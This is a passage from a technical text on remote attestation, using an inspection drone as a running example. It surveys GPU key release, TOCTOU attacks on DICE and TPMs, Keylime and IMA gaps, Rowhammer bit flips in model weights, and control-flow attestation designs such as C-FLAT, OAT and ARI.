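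NVIDIA recommends encrypting a model to protect it. In its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's provider encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The virtual machine starts, obtains a fresh nonce and sends evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest system and the software that will run the model. A key service checks all of this, then sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

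This assures the provider that only approved software can read the model. It gives the power company less assurance, because the approved software might have access to several models, and the evidence does not show which one examined the photographs. The company could ask for software that hashes the weights as it loads them and signs the hash along with the nonce. The processor's measurement would cover that software, so the hash would be as reliable as the software.

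### A modified driver that passed attestation

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user studying a Hopper GPU describes compiling and loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. The GPU's attestation did not cover the change and still passed, which surprised the user because the reference values included a set labelled "driver".

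A reply explained that those values cover firmware the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU does not measure the driver itself, which runs on the main processor and belongs in the virtual machine's measurement.

The user was investigating something else and did not report an attack. But according to Gu and colleagues, the modified driver negotiates the master key from which the virtual machine and the GPU derive all their shared keys. A malicious driver could leak that key, exposing the photographs and the weights, while the GPU's evidence remained correct. This would work only if an attacker got the altered driver into the virtual machine and the verifier relied on the GPU's evidence alone or on a processor measurement that left out the driver.

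The fix is to include the driver in the processor's evidence. The user suggested dm-verity or another Linux feature that hashes files before use. If the driver is on a dm-verity disk and the root hash of the disk's hash tree is among the kernel's startup options, a launch measurement like Verda's covers the driver indirectly. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes the driver in the guest system's image and requires the image's hash to be on file before the key service releases any production key.

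### Why some parts remain unmeasured

Many parts cannot produce evidence. A motor controller that costs a few dollars may have no protected secret and no code that runs before its main firmware. The Trusted Computing Group does not expect every component to support attestation. It suggests giving the verifier a description of how the device is put together, to show which parts the evidence covers. A verdict for the drone could then list the motor controllers as unmeasured, which is more useful than leaving them out.

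Other parts change too often to have a fixed reference value. Maps may change every week and flight plans every day. Even hardware measurements can change for good reasons. In an advisory, NVIDIA describes a repair that permanently disables faulty memory channels in a GPU. The repair changed the GPU's measurements, which older driver versions treated as a mismatch, so healthy GPUs failed attestation. An operator who sees many such false alarms may be tempted to remove the measurement from the policy.

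Suppliers also differ in what they publish. The IETF's wiki describes a public NVIDIA service with reference values for GPUs, network cards and switches. But NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* marks only some of one network card's measurements as part of the published reference file. A verifier can read the others but has no official values to compare them with. Other suppliers, such as the maker of a drone's camera, may publish no reference values.

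Fuller evidence also reveals more about the owner. According to the notice for its reference service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identities of GPUs. Intel offers a local checker that avoids sending each GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, but the checker still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A list of the drone's plug-ins and maps could show which sites the operator inspects.

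Hashing does not always hide this information. If a setting has only 101 possible values, anyone who sees its hash can try all 101 and find the match. The drone can prevent this by hashing the setting together with a random number and giving that number only to the verifier.

### Models that change in the field

Suppose the drone retrains its vision model every night on photographs its operator has corrected. After the first night, no other drone has the same weights, so the manufacturer cannot publish a reference value for them. The verifier can no longer check whether the weights are approved, but it can request evidence of how they were produced.

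To support this, the drone would measure three things that do have reference values: the factory model, the update program and the limits on what that program may change. It would also keep a log. Each entry would contain a hash of the new weights, a hash of the training photographs and the result of a fixed test. A running hash ties the entries together:

R<sub>n</sub> = H(R<sub>n−1</sub> || H(entry n))

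The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft has a field for this kind of running measurement. The values below are again invented.

| Event | Hash of the log entry | Running hash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Factory model installed | 71e4 | 61fa |
| First night's update | 3e52 | b907 |
| Second night's update | c48d | 2ad6 |

The drone signs the last running hash, 2ad6, along with the verifier's nonce, and sends the log. If somebody removed the second update from the log, the verifier will calculate b907 and notice the difference. An intruder might instead restore both the log and the running hash from the day before. To detect this, either the drone needs storage that resists rollback, or the verifier has to remember the last running hash it saw and require the next log to continue from it.

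The log is only as reliable as the program that writes it. It shows which changes the measured program made and in what order, but not whether the photographs were misleading or the new weights are worse than the old ones. A verifier with the photographs could repeat the training and compare the hashes, but parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The weights can then differ slightly, which makes their hashes completely different even though nobody has tampered with anything.

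A designer can reduce the problem by freezing most of the model and letting the drone train only a small add-on. The frozen part then keeps its reference value, and the verifier needs the log only for the add-on. The benefit is limited because even a small add-on can change the model's outputs considerably.

The manufacturer could also collect the corrected photographs from the whole fleet, train one new model, test it and sign it. Every drone would then have a model with a published hash, but the operator would have to upload its photographs and wait for the next release. Alternatively, a drone could use its own retrained model for routine inspections and load the signed one when the power company requires a known model at a substation.

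## Changes to software after it has been measured

DICE measures software only at boot, so the inspection drone keeps its valid keys and certificates even if an intruder later changes its flight software in memory. The altered software can then sign the verifier's nonce and present a certificate with the approved measurement, 2b77.

The *time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap* is the period after a measurement when the measured software can change unnoticed. On a device that measures software only at boot, the gap lasts until the next restart.

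TPMs have the same problem. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) points out that a TPM's registers describe code as it was when the computer measured it, which may be long before the TPM signs a report or releases a key. The researchers wrote a small login program, let the computer measure it, and then altered it in memory from inside the operating system's kernel. The program began accepting wrong passwords, but the TPM's registers did not change. The researchers could also restore the original code, so a later measurement would not reveal the change.

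This required control of the kernel's memory, which Bratus and colleagues chose as a worst case. To fix the problem, they proposed having the processor's memory hardware raise an alarm whenever anything wrote to measured memory, so that the TPM's registers could record the change. They built a prototype that imitated the new hardware with a software layer beneath the operating system.

### Reusing a key after a restart

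Restarting a DICE device should expose any altered software stored in its flash memory, because that software gets a different measurement and key.

However, the altered software can use the old private key instead of its new one. The old key was in memory when the intruder took over, and a saved copy works for as long as verifiers accept the old software.

| What the intruder does | Evidence before a restart | Evidence after a restart |
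|---|---|---|
| Changes the program in memory only | Accepted wrongly | Accepted correctly, because the change is gone |
| Also changes the program in flash | Accepted wrongly | Refused |
| Also saves the old key and its certificate | Accepted wrongly | Accepted wrongly |

In *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*, Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022) demonstrated the last case on an nRF52840, a low-cost Bluetooth microcontroller. After they altered its firmware and restarted it, the chip kept passing attestation with the earlier key. They confirmed with a debugger that the flash memory's contents had changed. Their test verifier sent a nonce and checked both the signature and the certificate, so the verifier's checks were not at fault.

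The attack requires a memory-corruption bug in the firmware, which is a programming error that lets incoming data overwrite memory it should not reach. The attacker must also know the firmware in detail, for example by buying one device and getting past its read protection. Since a manufacturer usually ships the same firmware on every unit, one purchased device can be enough to attack a whole fleet over the network.

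The experiment shows what an attacker can do with such a bug, but not how many devices have one. The researchers put the bug in the firmware themselves and tested one type of microcontroller, excluding larger Linux and Windows machines. They do give reasons to expect real cases. Small devices often run software written in C or C++, where these errors are common, and many lack the usual defences. They cite a survey that included 20 operating systems for very small devices. Three could stop the processor from running data as code, one could detect certain overwrites, and none could randomise where programs sit in memory.

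According to Hristozov and colleagues, the weakness affected every DICE variant they considered, because the top layer in each holds an attestation key. If a DICE Protection Environment isolated from that layer held the private key instead, an intruder in the top layer could not copy it, but could still request signatures until the next restart.

### Five repairs and their costs

Hristozov and colleagues compared five ways to prevent or limit the attack.

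| Repair | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An update that fixes the bug | The new software has a new key, and verifiers can refuse the old one | Someone has to discover the bug and write a fix |
| Secure boot with an enforced reset | The altered firmware does not start after the reset | An extra chip or a protected processor mode, and interruptions |
| A nonce or counter for each boot in the key derivation | A key saved from an earlier boot stops working | Permanent storage, and a restart for every new attestation |
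| Using and deleting the key before any network service starts | An intruder who arrives over the network finds no key | Permanent storage, and a restart for every new attestation |
| Memory-safe code | Many of the bugs that expose the key disappear | Rewriting existing C and C++ code |

A firmware update that fixes the exploited bug needs no new hardware and can also reveal infected devices. If a drone should have the new release but cannot answer with the new key, it may still be running the altered software. An update that leaves the bug in place achieves little, because the attacker can break in again and copy the new key. The bug may also go undiscovered for years, during which infected drones would keep passing attestation.

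Secure boot rejects altered firmware at the next restart, but malware that controls the device may prevent it from restarting. The device therefore needs a reset mechanism that its main software cannot disable.

**A new key for each boot.** The verifier can send the drone a nonce before a restart, and the drone can then mix it into its keys. Suppose the nonce is b61d. The operating system could derive the flight software's secret as follows:

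CDI<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(e70b, H(2b77 || b61d))

The operating system would also put the nonce, b61d, in the flight software's certificate, so the verifier could reject a key from any earlier boot. Hristozov and colleagues suggest adding the nonce at the first updatable layer. In the simplest DICE designs, that would change the device identity key at every boot and invalidate its factory certificate. Adding the nonce one or two layers higher avoids this, provided the layers underneath are intact.

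This method needs no extra chip, and the device can control when it restarts. But it doesn't detect an intruder who breaks in after the restart, because that intruder has the current key until the verifier requests another boot.

The drone could attest as its first action after booting and erase its attestation key before accepting any network traffic. Because it could not receive a nonce, it would have to start the exchange itself and use a stored counter to show that the evidence was new. It could then present the verdict to the traffic service under the passport model. But it would need a second private key to prove that the verdict belonged to it, and an intruder could steal that key later. A short expiry time on the verdict would limit the damage.

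Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most accidental overwrites of memory, and Hristozov and colleagues consider Rust comparable to C and C++ in speed and program size. Rust suits new projects better than products with years of existing code. It doesn't stop attackers who get in by other means, such as a stolen maintenance password.

Hristozov and colleagues conclude that either a new key for each boot or early deletion offers good security with acceptable overhead for most uses. Both could work for the inspection drone, whose operator can restart it on the ground before each flight. They would be harder to use on a machine that runs for months without a restart.

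### The Lazarus watchdog

Many microcontrollers have a *watchdog timer*, which resets the chip unless software regularly restarts the countdown. This is useful after a crash, but malware can restart the countdown as easily as the original program. An *authenticated watchdog* restarts the countdown only when it receives a signed message, called a ticket, from a server that manages the device.

Earlier designs used a separate microcontroller for this, which could be as complex as the device it protected. In Lazarus, Huber and colleagues built an authenticated watchdog from an ordinary timer and a protected processor mode that the main software cannot enter. It works in this order:

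1. After a reset, trusted boot code stores the server's public key and starts the timer.
2. The protected code generates a nonce, and the main software sends it to the server.
3. If the server is satisfied with the device, it returns a signed ticket for that nonce.
4. The protected code checks the ticket and extends the deadline.
5. If the deadline passes without a valid ticket, the timer resets the chip.
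6. The boot code checks the main software and, if necessary, downloads a clean copy before starting it.

Malware can block the messages, but the device then resets when the deadline passes. Malware also cannot forge a ticket or reuse one issued for an earlier nonce. The server can therefore force a device to restart by withholding tickets, for example after a serious bug is disclosed. The server should have a corrected release ready, since an attacker could otherwise exploit the same bug again after the restart.

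Lazarus also blocks some other ways malware could make a device unreachable, such as switching the chip into a sleep mode that stops the timer, disabling the network hardware, or wearing out the flash memory by constantly rewriting it. The protected code controls access to the parts of the chip that these attacks need.

Huber and colleagues tested Lazarus on an NXP microcontroller running FreeRTOS, a small operating system. They had to add only one task to FreeRTOS and measured a negligible effect on running speed. They assume that the server and the core of Lazarus are secure, that attackers have no physical access, and that nobody can block the network for long.

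### Forced resets in flight

A wall-mounted sensor can restart at almost any time, but Hristozov and colleagues call enforced resets especially unsuitable for safety-critical equipment such as car control units. A multirotor drone is a similar case because it has no lift when its motors stop. Ignoring air resistance, it would fall about 5 metres in the first second and 44 metres in three seconds.

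Losing the radio link makes this worse, because the watchdog cannot tell whether the server has withheld a ticket or the link has failed. If the drone needed a ticket every minute, someone with a jammer could block the tickets and bring it down, even if it had no malware on board. The assumption that nobody can block the network for long is much weaker for an aircraft than for a factory sensor.

The operator could set a deadline longer than any flight. A drone that can fly for 40 minutes might collect a 60-minute ticket just before takeoff and restart after landing. An intruder who broke in during the flight could then stay in control for up to an hour. Uncompromised flight software would also block takeoff when too little time was left, but compromised software might take off ten minutes before the deadline.

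Putting the flight controller on a separate chip would therefore be safer. The watchdog could reset the main computer while the flight controller kept the drone level and landed it. To do this, the flight controller would need to work without the main computer's position estimates or commands. Resetting the flight controller would still cause the same problem, but its software can be smaller and have fewer external connections.

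### Hardware that records changes to memory

A device can provide evidence about changes while it runs, without waiting for a restart. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, treats an application's static identity and its runtime state as separate layers of evidence.

Hashing the program again at intervals can miss malware that removes itself before each check. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of electricity meters that attest once a day. Malware could report false readings for most of the day and restore the correct program shortly before the check. An unpredictable schedule does not solve this, because the request arrives over the network and the malware may detect it before the check starts.

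The RATA design adds a small hardware circuit that detects writes to program memory. The circuit records the time of the latest change in an area that no software can alter, and the device includes this record in its evidence. Suppose a manufacturer last updated a motor controller on 3 May. If the controller reports the right code and a latest change on 3 May, its program memory has not changed since the update. A latest change on 17 May would mean that something wrote to that memory after the update and, if the reported code is still right, may have restored the original afterwards.

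RATA has two versions because many small chips have no trustworthy clock. On those chips, RATA records a challenge from the verifier instead of a time. The verifier knows when it issued each challenge, so it can still estimate when the software changed. This version has to authenticate the verifier's requests, or it could accept false challenges from an attacker.

RATA also makes most checks faster. If the record shows no change since the last successful check, the device doesn't have to read all its program memory again. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) gives the example of an 8 MHz microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of program memory. A check takes about 50 milliseconds with RATA, compared with one second with VRASED, the attestation design that RATA's main version builds on.

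The key reuse that Hristozov and colleagues demonstrated would not work against this design. Only fixed attestation code can read the secret key, so malware in the main program cannot copy it. Any write to program memory would also appear in the record.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues formally verified both versions and tested them on reconfigurable hardware, but a manufacturer would have to add the circuit to its chips. The design is for very small processors that run code directly from program memory. It would suit some motor controllers better than the drone's main computer, which loads programs into general-purpose memory all the time. RATA reports changes but does not prevent them. It also misses attacks that misuse existing code without changing it; detecting those requires control-flow evidence.

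### Linux integrity measurement and Keylime

Computers that run Linux can use the kernel's *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA). Its policy specifies which files to measure, such as every program that runs. The kernel hashes each such file before use, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register with it. This covers programs that start hours after boot, including newly installed ones.

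Keylime is an open-source system for checking these logs remotely. An agent on the computer collects the log and a signed report from the TPM. A separate verifier requests them repeatedly, confirms that the log matches the TPM's register, and compares each hash with an approved list. According to the Keylime documentation, the system marks the computer as failed if a file has been altered or is not on the list. The operator can set Keylime to then revoke the computer's network and disk encryption keys, which cuts it off from other machines.

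*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested this arrangement on rented servers. The researchers measured every program that ran and every file that the administrator account read, then compiled the Linux kernel from that account, which opens a very large number of files. IMA caused no noticeable slowdown, and Keylime could detect a violation in under one second. In practice, the detection delay also depends on how often the verifier requests a report.

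IMA shortens the time-of-check to time-of-use gap but does not close it, because it measures files, not running programs. The altered login program in the experiment by Bratus and colleagues would have passed because its file never changed. *PDRIMA* (2025) lists several later extensions of IMA, such as separate logs for containers (isolated groups of programs) and measurement of text files that IMA normally leaves out. All of them rely on a correct kernel. An intruder who takes over the kernel cannot remove hashes already in the TPM's register, but can prevent new ones from being added.

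Keylime's *Attestation Security* says that the system supports only TPM-based attestation. The inspection drone has only DICE, so its operator would have to add a TPM or adapt Keylime. Keylime would be easier to use on the power company's server, which examines the photographs.

### False alarms and gaps in Keylime

*Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Keylime as a case study. According to the summary in *PRA-TLS* (2026), the study found that unexpected operating system updates caused healthy machines to fail attestation, and that five weaknesses let attackers avoid detection by IMA.

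An automatic update replaces program files, and their new hashes cause false alarms until someone adds them to the approved list. The operator can avoid this by turning off automatic updates, keeping its own copy of the update server, and adding each release's hashes to the list before making the release available. This takes extra work and delays security fixes. Ignoring alarms after an update would be riskier, because an intruder could install software then without being noticed.

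False alarms are more serious if the response is automatic. Mistakenly revoking a server's network keys may interrupt a service, while revoking the keys of a drone flying over a substation could cut its control link.

Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, described two kinds of missed detection in a February 2025 message to Linux developers. Several of the case study's authors work at the same university.

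IMA measures an unchanged file only once between restarts, which leaves a gap. Operators often configure Keylime to ignore certain folders, such as those for temporary files. If a program runs from an ignored folder, its hash enters the log, but Keylime takes no action. If someone then moves the program elsewhere on the same file system, IMA treats it as the same file and adds no new entry, so Keylime may miss it until the next restart. Similarly, if a computer has not restarted since a security update, someone could roll back a program by running its old, vulnerable version again, without creating a new log entry.

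Operators can reduce the risk by ignoring as few folders as possible, deleting old program versions and restarting after security updates. A restart clears the record of what IMA has already measured, so everything that runs afterwards gets a new entry.

The other problem involves scripts, which are programs stored as text that another program, called an *interpreter*, reads and runs. IMA measures a script that a user runs directly, but it may measure only the interpreter if the user starts the interpreter and gives it the script as input. If the drone's small language model had plug-ins written as scripts, Keylime might report an approved interpreter without showing which scripts it was running.

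Measuring every file that any program reads would include the scripts, but Wang expected this to be too slow and too hard to manage, because ordinary data changes constantly. He suggested instead that interpreters report to the kernel which of their inputs are code. That would require changing each interpreter, and the kernel would have to trust what the interpreter reports.

### Memory faults in a loaded model

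A model can change after loading even if no program writes to it. Computer memory stores bits as electrical charges, and a failing chip or a stray particle can flip a bit. *Rowhammer* attacks cause such faults deliberately. Reading one row of memory cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, including rows the attacker's program has no permission to access.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto flipped bits in the weights of image-recognition models in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics card for workstations and servers. In the worst case, a single flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

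One bit can have such a large effect because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and ten for its finer digits. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110 and changes the weight to 32,768, while flipping the last of the ten finer bits would change it only to about 0.5005. An enormous weight in an early part of a network can overwhelm the calculations that follow.

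The fault leaves the model's file and its hash unchanged. If the vision model's weights had the hash 8d13 when the drone loaded them, the drone's evidence would still contain 8d13. Neither RATA's record of writes nor IMA's log of files would reveal the fault, because it involves no write to the affected memory and no new file.

The attack needed a program running on the same GPU as the model, with the GPU's error correction switched off. It is therefore more relevant to shared servers than to a drone that runs only its operator's software. A customer can reduce the risk by renting a whole GPU, but accidental faults can occur on any machine.

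*Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory stores extra bits with the data so the hardware can repair one flipped bit and usually detect two. It would have corrected the single-bit faults in this experiment. On the A6000, turning it on can slow models by up to 10% and reduces available memory by about 6%. ECC can still fail when several bits flip in the same small group. A power company that relies on a rented GPU should require ECC and ask for evidence that it is on, if the hardware can provide it.

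The drone could also hash its weights again while it runs. Hashing the 100 MB vision model takes 0.2 seconds, so one check per minute would use about 0.3% of the main computer's time. The check would have to read the copy in memory, because the file in flash would still be correct. The drone could produce bad results for up to a minute before a check fails, so when one does, it should mark the photographs it has examined since the last successful check for another inspection.

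## Attesting what a program executed

An intruder can take control of the inspection drone's flight software without changing its code. A running program constantly rewrites the memory that holds its working data, such as sensor readings and settings. The same memory holds *return addresses*, which determine where the processor continues after it finishes a routine. An attacker who exploits a memory-corruption bug can change both the data and the addresses. The code stays the same, so its hash would still be 2b77 even if the drone computed it during the attack.

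The ten lines below are a simplified flight-control loop:

```
 1  read the sensors
 2  if there is a new GPS position:
 3      update the drone's position
 4  while there is a waypoint message to read:
 5      copy the waypoint into the route
 6  if the battery is low:
 7      set the destination to home
 8  calculate the motor speeds
 9  send the speeds to the motors
10  go back to line 1
```

If the routine in line 5 does not check the length of a waypoint message, an overlong message could overwrite the routine's return address and make the processor jump to code that normally stops the motors after landing. In *return-oriented programming*, a more elaborate version of this attack, the attacker combines many short pieces of existing code to do something the developers never wrote.

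The attacker could also leave the return address alone and change other data. Overwriting the battery reading could make the drone fly home even though its battery was full. Overwriting the stored home coordinates would send it to the wrong place the next time its battery ran low. Either way, the program would follow a path through the code that its developers intended to allow.

### Recording the path with C-FLAT

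*Control-flow attestation* gives a verifier evidence of the path a program took through its code. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, presented a version for small devices. It divides a program into blocks, each ending at a *branch*, an instruction that can make the processor continue somewhere other than the next instruction. It then works as follows:

1. The verifier analyses the program in advance and computes the hash that each valid path should produce.
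2. The verifier sends the device a nonce and names the part of the program to attest.
3. At every branch, extra code in the program reports the current block to a measurement engine in a protected part of the processor.
4. The engine combines the block's identifier with the running hash.
5. When that part of the program ends, the engine signs the final hash and the nonce with a key that only it can use.
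6. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the hash among the valid ones.

The table shows one pass through the flight-control loop with a new GPS position, no waypoint messages and a good battery. Each block takes its name from its first line, and the hashes are invented.

| Block | Lines | Running hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | H(0, 1) = 5b1e |
| 3 | 3 | H(5b1e, 3) = c07a |
| 4 | 4 | H(c07a, 4) = 3d94 |
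| 6 | 6 | H(3d94, 6) = a6f2 |
| 8 | 8 to 10 | H(a6f2, 8) = 0e8b |

Like a TPM register, the running hash depends on every entry and the order of the entries. If the processor jumped from line 5 to the routine that stops the motors, the resulting hash would not match that of any valid path.

C-FLAT still needs ordinary attestation of the code, because an intruder who could rewrite the program could remove the calls to the measurement engine.

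### How loops multiply the valid paths

Lines 2 and 6 each have two possible outcomes. If up to five waypoint messages can arrive during a pass, line 4 has six, so a single pass has 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 valid paths and two passes have 576. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a fast control loop in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, runs 400 times a second. At that rate, one second of flight would have 24<sup>400</sup>, or about 10<sup>552</sup>, valid paths, which is too many for any verifier to list.

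C-FLAT avoids this by treating each loop as a separate program. When the processor enters a loop, the engine saves the current hash and starts a new one from zero. It hashes the path of each repetition and counts how often each path occurs. After the loop, it resumes from the saved hash, and the report lists the loop's paths and their counts separately.

Handling the waypoint loop this way leaves each pass of the main loop with only four valid hashes, however long the drone flies. But the counts don't show the verifier the order in which the different passes occurred.

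Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi 2 running the control program of a syringe pump, a device that dispenses small amounts of liquid. They planted a memory bug and built three attacks:

- The first used existing code to move the syringe when nobody had requested it, and produced an unknown hash.
- The second changed the variable that sets the amount of liquid.
- The third changed a table that the program uses to recognise key presses.

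The last two attacks followed valid paths but changed how many times a loop ran. The verifier could detect them only with information about how much liquid the user had ordered or whether anyone had pressed a key. C-FLAT would not detect a change to the drone's home coordinates, because no branch or loop count depends on them.

The time that attestation adds rises in proportion to the number of branches. It added 1.2 seconds to dispensing half a millilitre, which can take an hour in medical use. In a second test, on a soldering iron's temperature controller, it added 237 microseconds to each pass of the control loop. That delay is negligible if the loop runs once a second. In a loop that runs 400 times a second, it would use 9.5% of the available time, and a real flight controller has far more branches.

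### Checking an operation and its data with OAT

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) attests one operation at a time, such as moving a robotic arm. Developers mark where the operation begins and ends. OAT records one bit for each decision the program makes during the operation, so the verifier doesn't need a list of valid hashes.

Suppose the drone makes a pass with a new GPS position, one waypoint message and a good battery. The record would be 1, 1, 0, 0. The verifier follows these bits through its own copy of the program:

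- At line 2, the 1 leads to line 3.
- At line 4, the next 1 leads to line 5 and back.
- At line 4 again, the first 0 ends the loop.
- At line 6, the last 0 skips line 7.

When a program works out a jump's destination while running, OAT records the address. Returns happen too often for OAT to store every return address, so it hashes them, and the verifier recalculates the hash from the path it has reconstructed. Hashing the return addresses made the records 97% smaller on average than storing them would have.

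OAT also protects *critical variables*, the data that can affect an operation's outcome. Whenever the program writes one, OAT saves a copy in the protected part of the processor, then compares the two values when the program next reads the variable. An overlong message that overwrites the variable leaves the copy unchanged.

The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, automatically finds variables that control branches, such as the battery reading. A developer has to mark others, such as the home coordinates. In the flight-control example, the results would be as follows:

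| What the attacker changes | Hash of the code | C-FLAT's result | OAT's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return address | Unchanged | Invalid path | Invalid path |
| Battery reading in memory | Unchanged | Valid path, suspicious only if the verifier knows the battery was full | Altered variable |
| Home coordinates in memory | Unchanged | Valid path | Altered variable, if a developer marked it |
| GPS signal outside the drone | Unchanged | Valid path | Valid path, no altered variable |

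OAT misses the false GPS signal because the flight software itself writes the wrong position to memory, so the variable and its copy agree.

Sun and colleagues ran five embedded programs on a development board with an Arm Cortex-A53 processor. Attestation slowed the operations by 2.7% on average and by 4.5% at most, for a rover's motor controller. The researchers also planted bugs in the programs. In these tests, which they describe as simple, OAT detected an overwritten code address, a corrupted variable and an operation that nobody had requested.

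The percentages are low partly because the operations took between 2.5 and 10 seconds. Starting and finishing each attestation took about 64 milliseconds, longer than 25 passes of a loop that runs 400 times a second. OAT would therefore suit a command such as "photograph this insulator" better than the loop that keeps the drone level.

### Recording a whole mission with ARI

A drone on a mission makes most of its decisions without a command from the ground, so an attack may happen between the operations that a verifier checks. ARI therefore records the whole flight.

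Wang and colleagues counted more than 3.1 million control-flow events a second in ArduCopter, the version of ArduPilot for multirotor aircraft. Recording all of them with existing methods added 522% to the running time, enough to stop the drone from flying.

ARI reduces the work by dividing the software into isolated compartments. In critical ones, such as the controls that keep the aircraft level, it records decisions much as OAT does. Elsewhere, it records only jumps between compartments and when they occur. The isolation prevents a bug in unmonitored camera code, for example, from altering the flight controls' data. ARI also keeps its records in a shielded area of ordinary memory and signs them in batches, because switching to the protected part of the processor for every event would take too long.

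ARI increased ArduCopter's running time in simulation by 6.7% to 17.2% across four choices of compartments. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter and timed 22 tasks. Each took 4% to 30% longer, but its average time stayed within its limit, though individual runs could still have been late. For a syringe pump and an oxygen concentrator, the researchers also calculated worst-case times and found that all tasks could still meet their deadlines.

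The recorded times can expose an attack in which every path is valid. If someone jams the drone's GPS signal irregularly, the drone skips line 3 in some passes and reaches the motor commands slightly earlier than in others. This uneven timing can make an aircraft unstable. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect by changing a setting in ArduCopter instead of jamming a real signal, and ARI's records showed the irregular timing. The overhead in this test was 7.4%. The records don't show the cause, so poor reception might look much the same as jamming.

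### Data shared between drones with DIAT

Drones that fly in formation may have to check one another's data without help from the ground. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a drone that must move towards its neighbour to avoid an obstacle. Before it moves, it must check that the neighbour's reported position is genuine.

In DIAT, the neighbour sends its position with evidence of how its software produced it. The neighbour attests only the software modules that read or process that data, which is much less work than attesting the whole flight controller. The modules need strong isolation from one another and from the operating system, or unmonitored code could alter the result.

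DIAT records which transitions between blocks occurred and how often, but not their order. The verifier's work therefore grows in proportion to the size of the record, so another drone can be the verifier. But an attacker who only rearranges valid transitions leaves the record unchanged.

The researchers built DIAT into PX4, another open-source flight controller. DIAT detects any transition that the program does not allow, but a verifier needs an extra rule to recognise a suspicious number of valid transitions. In simulations of large networks, DIAT took about four times as long as authenticating the data with ordinary signatures.

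DIAT assumes that sensor readings are correct, so a drone receiving a false GPS signal could send the wrong position with valid evidence. It also doesn't cover attacks that change data without changing the program's execution path.

### Proofs of execution and real-time devices

A *proof of execution* shows that a device ran a particular function in response to a request and that the function produced a particular output. The device signs a hash of the function's code, the output and the verifier's nonce. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) explain in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* that this can protect sensor data from the start, even on a device that may be compromised. A motor controller could use it to show that its temperature routine, not malware, produced a reading of 61 degrees.

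Wang and colleagues point out that a proof of execution does not show whether an attacker diverted the program while it ran. If the temperature routine has a memory bug, the verifier also needs evidence of the path the routine took.

Earlier designs required the function to run without interruption because other software could alter its working data during a pause. This is a problem for a drone, where a 50-millisecond function would block 20 passes of a loop that runs 400 times a second. The version by Joia Neto and colleagues works with the task scheduling of FreeRTOS, the small operating system used in the Lazarus tests, and runs on a Cortex-M33, a low-power Arm processor.

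A device also needs a safe response when it detects a violation. Many systems use *control-flow integrity*, which blocks invalid jumps on the device itself and may stop the whole program. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents PAIR, a hardware design that keeps other tasks running and stops only the offending task until someone updates it. This would work well for a fault in the drone's camera software, but the drone would need a backup if the stopped task controlled the motors.

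In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested another attestation system on autopilots for robotic vehicles. They report that it handles both diverted programs and data-only attacks within real-time limits, and that operations run faster than with earlier methods.

### Long records and incomplete models

ARI's records for an hour of ArduCopter flight ranged from 0.03 to 0.65 gigabytes, depending on the compartments, compared with 1.16 gigabytes for recording everything. Sending the largest record during the flight would need a steady 1.4 megabits per second, which a drone over a remote power line may not have. An attacker could also fill the log by creating huge numbers of events. ARI limits how much each pass of the control loop can record, so the log keeps running but may omit some events.

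Checking the control flow of an hour's flight took up to 10.4 minutes on a workstation. If the drone uploads its records after landing, the result can help the operator investigate a fault or decide about the next flight, but it comes too late to stop the flight that was recorded. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) treat a correct verdict that misses a physical deadline as grounds for refusal.

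The verifier also needs a model of correct behaviour. C-FLAT's prototype found its valid paths by running the program on a set of inputs. If nobody had triggered the drone's emergency landing during those runs, the verifier would classify a real emergency landing as an attack. OAT can reconstruct a path that no earlier run followed, but it still needs the valid destinations for every jump whose address the program calculates. ARI also needs normal execution times, which can differ between missions.

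Someone then has to decide which parts of the program to monitor. In a study by Wang and colleagues, 21 developers chose from ARI's built-in policies to detect three known kinds of attack. About 94% of their first choices worked, and developers with no experience of robotic vehicles made most of the mistakes. The study does not show how well developers would prepare for an attack not described to them.

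Even a complete model describes only what the program can do. If the developers made an arithmetic mistake in line 8, the drone would calculate the wrong motor speeds while following a valid execution path.

### Why the path reveals little about a neural network

The drone's vision model decides mainly through arithmetic. It multiplies pixel values by weights, adds the results and repeats this through many layers. The program performs the same operations in the same order for almost every photograph, and only the numbers change.

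Suppose the last step combines two values, *a* and *b*, from the earlier layers:

score = 0.9*a* + 0.4*b*

The program reports a crack if the score is at least 0.6.

| Insulator | *a* | *b* | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
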